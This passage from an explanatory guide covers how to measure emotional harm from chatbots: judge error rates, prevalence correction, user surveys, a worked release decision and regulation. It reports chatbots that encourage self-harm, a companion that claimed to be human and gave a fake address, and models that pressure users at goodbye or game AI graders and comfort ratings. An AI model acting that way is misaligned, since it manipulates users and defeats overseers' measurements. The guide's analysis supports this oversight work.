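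Two researchers read every message that the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, 17% in one passage and 33% elsewhere, so both need checking against the data before anyone quotes them.

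These percentages don't measure how common the problems are among chatbot users. People entered the study because they had been harmed, and the researchers removed logs without delusions, so the study would have found delusions in every log even if only one user in a million had them. Two participants also account for nearly half of the messages, though the researchers reduced that problem in their main chart by averaging across participants. The study had no comparison group, so the chatbot may have been just as flattering to people who came to no harm. Applying the same codes to the logs of equally heavy users who report no harm would show which behaviours distinguish the harmful conversations.

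The news site Futurism called this study "huge" in the headline of Dupré (2026), *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. The study covers a huge number of messages, but they come from a small number of people.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 2% of conversations contain the problem an evaluator is looking for. The judge finds 80% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the others (its specificity). In 10,000 conversations:

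| | Judge flags it | Judge clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem present | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Problem absent | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 6.5% of conversations, more than three times the true rate, and only 160 of its 650 flags (25%) are correct. Most of its flags are false because conversations without the problem outnumber those with it 49 to 1.

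In the delusional-spirals study, the judge had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 88% on 280 randomly chosen pairs of a message and a code. It flagged 17.5% of the pairs, but a majority of human raters agreed that the code applied in only 8.9%, and only 39% of the flags were right. Apart from the hand-checked figures on suicide and violence, the study's percentages come directly from this judge, so some are probably too high.

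False flags are a bigger problem for rarer harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* calls conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking extremely rare. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, but cautioned that its figures were rough. At that rate, 70 of every 100,000 users would show such signs, and a judge with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 100 of the others.

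### Correcting the flag rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to the true prevalence. Flags come from two sources, real cases that the judge finds and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges:

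prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this recovers the true rate:

(0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 ÷ 0.75 = 0.02

The answer depends heavily on the specificity. If the judge still flags 6.5% of conversations but the evaluator has the specificity slightly wrong, the estimate changes a lot:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
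|---|---|
| 93% | Below zero |
| 94% | 0.7% |
| 95% (correct) | 2.0% |
| 96% | 3.3% |
| 97% | 4.5% |

Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less here. Assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% gives an estimate of 2.3% or 1.8%.

Evaluators have to estimate both error rates from conversations with trustworthy labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If the evaluator estimates specificity from 500 problem-free conversations, the prevalence plausibly ranges from 0 to 4.5%, even if the judge reads millions of conversations. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.6%. Lee and colleagues also advise labelling more conversations for whichever error rate contributes more uncertainty. In this example, the best split is roughly 27 problem-free conversations for every one with the problem.

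When the flag rate is lower than the judge's false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to study scientific peer review, sets such estimates to zero. In an estimate of harm, that zero would mean only that the evaluator can't distinguish real cases from false alarms.

If a judge misses most cases, an absence of flags is not reassuring, and no formula can use it to work out how common those cases are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure in automated transactions and flagged nothing in one batch.

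The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates wherever the evaluator uses it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two language models answering the same biology questions. The same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When evaluators measure error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's, the corrected comparison can favour the worse model.

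Suppose a company measures the 95% specificity on its old chatbot. The new one is warmer, so the judge raises more false alarms and its specificity falls to 93%. If the true prevalence is still 2%, the judge will flag about 8.5% of the new chatbot's conversations. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 4.6%, so the company would conclude that the problem had more than doubled.

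When false alarms are the main worry, it may be simpler to have people read the flagged conversations, as Moore and colleagues did for suicide and violence. The reviewers should also read a random sample of the unflagged conversations to estimate how many cases were missed. In the example, reading all 650 flagged conversations would find 160 real cases, and reading 1,000 of the 9,350 unflagged ones would find about four more. Scaling those four up to all 9,350 gives about 37 missed cases and a total of 197, close to the true 200. But an estimate based on four cases is uncertain, and the method requires people to read 1,650 private conversations.

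### Privacy and what it costs

Sharma and colleagues avoided reading users' conversations by using Clio, a tool that uses language models to classify conversations, describe the behaviour in them and group similar descriptions. The researchers saw only summaries of each group. This protects users but makes mistakes harder to catch, and the researchers noticed during development that some summaries did not fully match the transcripts. Privacy rules also kept them from following people over time, so they studied each conversation separately.

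The researchers checked the judge against a human on conversations that users had submitted with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They state that nobody viewed user data without permission. People who submit ratings may write differently from other users, so the judge's error rates could be different on ordinary conversations.

Moore and colleagues read participants' logs with their consent and an ethics board's approval. Software replaced names, email addresses and phone numbers with invented ones, and the researchers will not publish the full logs. Even without names, a long conversation may contain enough about someone's job, illness and divorce for a colleague to recognise them. It may also describe people who never consented, such as the woman's sister. Evaluators should keep the labels but delete their copies of the transcripts when they can, restrict who may read any transcripts they keep,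 and avoid publishing distinctive details or verbatim quotes.

### Linking logs to short surveys

The most direct way to find out how users felt is to ask some of them. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) linked users' survey answers to their accounts and ran automated classifiers on the same users' conversations, to compare what people said about themselves with how they used the chatbot.

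Researchers outside a company can ask users to donate their logs. In an earlier version of *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 1,131 Character.AI users completed a survey for $4, and 237 (21%) also contributed their chat histories for another $20. People with embarrassing histories may well have declined, so the researchers used a Heckman correction to adjust for who chose to donate. They later did the same for people who dropped out.

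A company can do better by surveying users after randomly chosen conversations. When a chat ends, the app asks whether the user felt uneasy, whether the chatbot treated them fairly, and whether the company may link their answers to the judge's label. A week later, it asks about regret. The company doesn't need to keep the transcript, and does so only if the user separately agrees.

Flagged conversations are scarce, so the company should survey a larger share of them and then weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 6.5% of conversations, and 30% of users in flagged conversations and 4% in the rest say they felt uneasy:

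0.065 × 30% + 0.935 × 4% = 1.95% + 3.74% ≈ 5.7%

Users whose conversations the judge flagged were more than seven times as likely to feel uneasy, but about two-thirds of the uneasy users (3.74 ÷ 5.69) had conversations that the judge did not flag. A company that investigated only flagged conversations would therefore miss most uneasy users.

Some people will ignore the survey, but the company can still run the judge on their conversations if its privacy terms allow. If the judge flags 6% of conversations from people who answered and 12% from people who didn't, the survey is missing many of the conversations that matter most. The company can give more weight to answers from flagged users, though this assumes they felt much the same as flagged users who didn't answer.

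## Using the results to judge a release

When a company decides whether to release a new model, its ratings, policy scores, survey answers and logs may conflict. OpenAI faced conflicting results when it updated ChatGPT in August 2026. The new model did worse on simulated self-harm conversations, but online tests had not shown a decline. Its score on emotional reliance also fell, from 0.989 to 0.961, though OpenAI did not treat the drop as statistically significant. On difficult prompts, the new model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI released it and promised to keep monitoring it. Whether the release was reasonable depends largely on whether the online tests were big enough to detect a rare failure.

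It is better to use each measure separately than to add them all into one score. If thumbs-up ratings rise by two points and reports of pressure rise by one, the total looks like an improvement. But the first figure is a share of ratings and the second is a share of users, and one person's enjoyment doesn't make up for another person feeling pressured. Before it sees any results, the company can set limits for the violation rate and the survey that a new version must not exceed. It can then use thumbs-up ratings to choose between versions that stay within both limits.

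### A worked example

In this invented example, a company gives a new version of its chatbot to a random half of a large group of consenting users for four weeks, while the others keep the old one. It then asks both groups whether the chatbot pressured them in the past week, and 10,000 people in each group answer. The company has agreed in advance not to release a version that clearly raises the share of people who say yes, unless further checks explain the rise.

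| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, as a share of ratings | 90% | 92% |
| Violation rate | 2% | 2% |
| Felt pressured in the past week | 4% | 5% |
| Felt pressured, and the feeling lasted until the next day or longer | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Felt pressured, among 1,000 people per group who often felt lonely before the test | 6% | 11% |
| Sorry about a conversation when asked a month later (5,000 answers per group) | 3.0% | 3.4% |
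| Average time in the chat after saying goodbye | 20 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Average time with other people per week | 14 hours | 14 hours |

The company first checks whether the rise from 4% to 5% could be chance. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 10,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0029

The true rise is plausibly between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points, which is one point plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the chatbot has 10 million weekly users, that means roughly 40,000 to 160,000 more people feeling pressured each week. With 1,000 answers per group, the range would have been from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 2.8, and the company would have needed more answers before deciding.

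The next step is to compare severity and duration. Most people in both groups said the feeling passed within a day, but the number who still felt it the next day tripled, from 20 to 60. A company that looked only at the headline figure would see a 25% rise and miss the increase in longer-lasting harm.

The company had decided in advance to examine lonely people separately. They make up a tenth of the sample but account for 50 of the 100 additional reports. Among everyone else, the rate rose from about 3.8% to 4.3%, which could just about be chance. Companies with other products will need to examine other groups. Teenagers are an obvious choice, but in *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*, US senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) argue that older people need attention too. They describe a man who had difficulty focusing after a stroke. An AI companion repeatedly assured him that it was a real person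 and gave him a fake address where they could meet.

The figures for later regret are largely inconclusive. The measured difference was 0.4 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 1.1, so the company shouldn't treat this result as evidence that people have no regrets.

The company measures outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, using the app's records and a question about time spent with other people. Users of the new version stay almost a minute longer after saying goodbye, so it has changed what they do. It doesn't seem to have reduced their time with friends, though four weeks may be too short to tell.

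Finally, some of the discomfort may be legitimate, for example if the chatbot urged someone with chest pain to see a doctor. Half of the people who felt pressured let the company read the conversation. Raters who don't know which version they are reading judge whether the chatbot was giving honest advice:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations read | 200 | 250 |
| Honest advice that the user disliked | 80 | 80 |
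| Unfair pressure | 120 | 170 |

If the other half were similar, the share of users who faced unfair pressure rose from 2.4% to 3.4%, and none of the increase came from honest advice. The raters also noticed that in most of the additional cases, the new version asked a question or made a plea just after the user said goodbye.

The company should not release this version. The rise is probably real, it falls heavily on lonely people, and it comes from a specific behaviour that developers can change. Waiting would mean giving up only a slightly higher approval rating, which may partly reflect the same friendliness that leads the chatbot to discourage people from leaving. The company should train the chatbot to accept a goodbye, then test it again on different users. A sensible condition for release is that the whole plausible range for any rise in pressure falls below half a point. By the earlier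 sample-size formula, testing this takes about 24,000 answers per group. The test should include extra users who are lonely, so that the company can check their results separately.

Some findings would reverse the decision. If the raters had found 120 cases of unfair pressure in both groups, the rise would have come from honest advice, and the company should release the new version and perhaps soften its wording. A large benefit could also justify releasing the new version. If it gave half as many dangerous answers about medicines, waiting would hurt people too, and the company might release it with a temporary instruction not to prolong goodbyes.

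The retest could also give a misleadingly good result. Suppose reports of pressure fall back to 4%, but people still stay for 75 seconds after saying goodbye. The chatbot may be using a kind of pressure that fewer people notice, so the company should keep the old version until it knows why people are staying.

### Training a chatbot on the measure

A company that trusts its survey will be tempted to train the chatbot on it, rewarding conversations that users report as comfortable. The chatbot can earn this reward by treating people better, but also by flattering them, avoiding unwelcome truths or pressuring them in ways they don't notice. Training reinforces whichever of these earns the reward most easily.

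Suppose a chatbot openly guilt-trips 1,000 users when they say goodbye, and 400 report feeling pressured. It then switches to hinting that it has something interesting to say, which keeps people just as long, but only 40 report pressure. Reports fall by 90%, but the chatbot is still pressuring all 1,000 users. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest this could happen, because the hint kept people longest without making others who read it more inclined to quit the app.

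The GPT-4o update showed the risk of rewarding a model for approval, and training against an AI judge can go wrong in a similar way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted, and reports that most feedback on the model was negative. This is one blogger's impression of other people's reactions, but it is a reason to check a judge's scores against what users think.

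One fault can also increase as another decreases. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones. This doesn't show that one change caused the other. But a company that measured only sycophancy would have missed the increase in these replies, which may have left some users feeling more dismissed.

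One remedy is to subtract the part of a score that comes from a known trick. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters:

68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 ≈ 64.7

An evaluator could similarly estimate how much flattery raises comfort ratings and subtract that amount. But flattery is harder to measure than length because it requires a judge, and the chatbot may learn to flatter in ways the judge misses. Other safeguards don't require the evaluator to know in advance how a chatbot might inflate its ratings.

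| Safeguard | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measures, which developers never use in training | A chatbot that does well only on the questions it was trained on | They wear out if developers keep choosing versions by them |
| Delayed reports, collected days or weeks later | Flattery or advice that people come to regret | They are slow, and some people never realise what happened |
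| Effects users can't notice, such as a shift in belief compared with a control group | Pressure too subtle for anyone to report | The effect may be harmless, or even good for the user |

OpenAI used held-out tests for GPT-6 Astra. After training had finished, it built some of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions. It also took half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacking model that had produced no training data.

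A held-out measure can become unreliable when a company uses it to choose among many versions, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a company tests 20 versions that all make 4% of users feel pressured, with about 4,300 answers for each. The standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so the best-scoring version will typically show a rate of about 3.4% by luck alone. The company should retest that version on new people before believing the improvement.

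The most useful pair of measures for a release decision is probably a held-out survey and an effect users can't notice. A chatbot that has learned only to hide its pressure on users should do well on the survey but badly on the other measure. Delayed reports usually arrive too late to stop a release, but they can justify withdrawing one.

### What AI companies publish

AI companies publish system cards with new models to describe their safety tests. OpenAI's system cards have covered emotional reliance since late 2025. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT that October, and The Decoder reports that compliance on emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%.

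OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. The benchmark covers emergencies, but also situations such as everyday stress and difficult relationships, which are closer to most of the experiences in this guide. By October, OpenAI had added it to the system card for an update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

Anthropic puts more emphasis on sycophancy. Its *Protecting well-being of users* covers how Claude handles suicide and self-harm and how the company has reduced sycophancy. Anthropic also reports setbacks in its system cards. It found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to people who discussed suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on claude.ai. This change protects people who use the website, but not necessarily those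 who use the models through another company's app.

Companies publish less about emotional manipulation. The GPT-6 Astra card includes tests for deceiving users, but they cover behavior such as falsely reporting that a coding task is finished. Its chapters on safety and alignment have no section on sycophancy or manipulating people's feelings. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in 2025, but the threshold is severe harm on a large scale. A chatbot that makes 5% of its users feel pressured would not reach it.

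Outside testers sometimes reach a less favourable conclusion than the company. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance. A month later, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can improve and still fall short of an outside tester's standard.

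Transluce, a research group, published a broader independent test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real people seek mental health support from their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic, but the results still depend on simulated users.

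In one test, OpenAI gives a new model conversations in which users flagged a factual error, then checks whether the model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. A company could do the same with replies that users reported made them feel pressured or dismissed. Such a test couldn't measure how common these replies are, but it would show whether a known fault had returned.

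Companies also survey and experiment on people, as in the earlier studies from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But the published scores on emotional reliance don't show how many users felt too dependent before and after an update.

### What the law asks for

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if all of the following are true:

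- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also applies only if the harm is significant. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

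Users don't have to feel manipulated for this test to be met, because they may be unaware of a subliminal technique. Feeling manipulated is also not enough, since a user who resents a guilt trip may not have changed any decision because of it. A randomised experiment is better evidence for the second condition, that the technique changed a decision, and a study of outcomes is better evidence for the third, that it caused significant harm. In the invented case, an extra minute of chatting would hardly count as significant harm. The same behaviour might cause significant harm if it kept a vulnerable person from sleep or company for months, and the Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time.

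California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

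From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. The referral count measures how the company responded, but not whether the response helped. For example, it would include the person in Chandra and colleagues' survey who felt alienated by a referral to a suicide hotline.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they measure, test and monitor negative impacts before and after release. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI, as Lennett (2025) reports in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*. The FTC also asked how they make money from engagement, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues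 Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*.

This inquiry is a study, not an enforcement action, and it sets no standard for companies to meet. In June 2026, the FTC had yet to publish its report, which its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said would also inform the agency's enforcement (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). In September, the FTC confirmed a separate and wider investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts, but the agency had not described the specific conduct it was examining (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*).

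China's rules address emotional harm most directly. Five government bodies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on July 15 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*). Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use (Xinhua, 2026). Their services also must not generate content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026).

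China published draft rules in late 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that they might cover only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. The final rules apply to "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research. It is still somewhat unclear whether they cover general chatbots, which people use for both work and emotional support. The duty to detect distress also makes a classifier's errors a legal matter, because flagging too little misses people in danger and flagging too much interrupts many who are fine.

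None of these laws or inquiries sets a limit on how many users may feel pressured, manipulated or uneasy.

### Objections to mandatory measures

A legislature could go further and require large chatbot companies to survey their users and publish the results. Not all critics of chatbot regulation have addressed this idea, but several of their arguments apply to it.

Some people see regulating the harm users experience as paternalism. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 1978 the FTC tried to restrict television advertisements for sugary food on children's programmes. The Washington Post mocked the plan, saying it would create a "great national nanny", and Congress curbed the agency's powers. A legal limit on the discomfort chatbots cause would deserve similar criticism, because companies could comply most easily by no longer telling users anything unwelcome.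 A duty to publish what users say about a chatbot is much less intrusive, and leaves them free to choose one that challenges them.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork of rules that complicates compliance without protecting children. By June, at least seven states had already restricted how chatbots interact with minors (MLex, 2026). Fifty different questionnaires would be worse than none, because nobody could compare the results. That is a reason to use one national questionnaire, and Ambrose supports transparency. Ferguson has also said that lawmakers need empirical evidence because the debate relies on anecdotes and high-profile incidents. A common survey would supply some of that evidence.

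Published figures could also mislead. In the worked example, the old version made 6% of lonely people and 3.8% of others feel pressured. The overall rate for the same chatbot would be 4.9% in an app where half the users are lonely, but 4.0% where a tenth are. A company could therefore improve its ranking by driving lonely people away. Publishing results for each group separately would remove much of this incentive, though small differences between companies would still mean little.

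Companies would also have reason to skew a compulsory survey by wording questions gently or asking only satisfied users. An independent body could write the questions, draw the sample and change some questions without notice. Small companies may not have the thousands of users needed for a precise estimate, so the requirement should apply first to the largest products.

Nobody has validated a questionnaire for most of these experiences in chatbot users, and for now this is the hardest objection to answer. If a law fixed the wording too early, companies would spend years optimising for a poor measure. A legislature could first require companies to disclose which questions they already ask, how many people answer them and what the results are, then choose a common set of questions once researchers have tested it.
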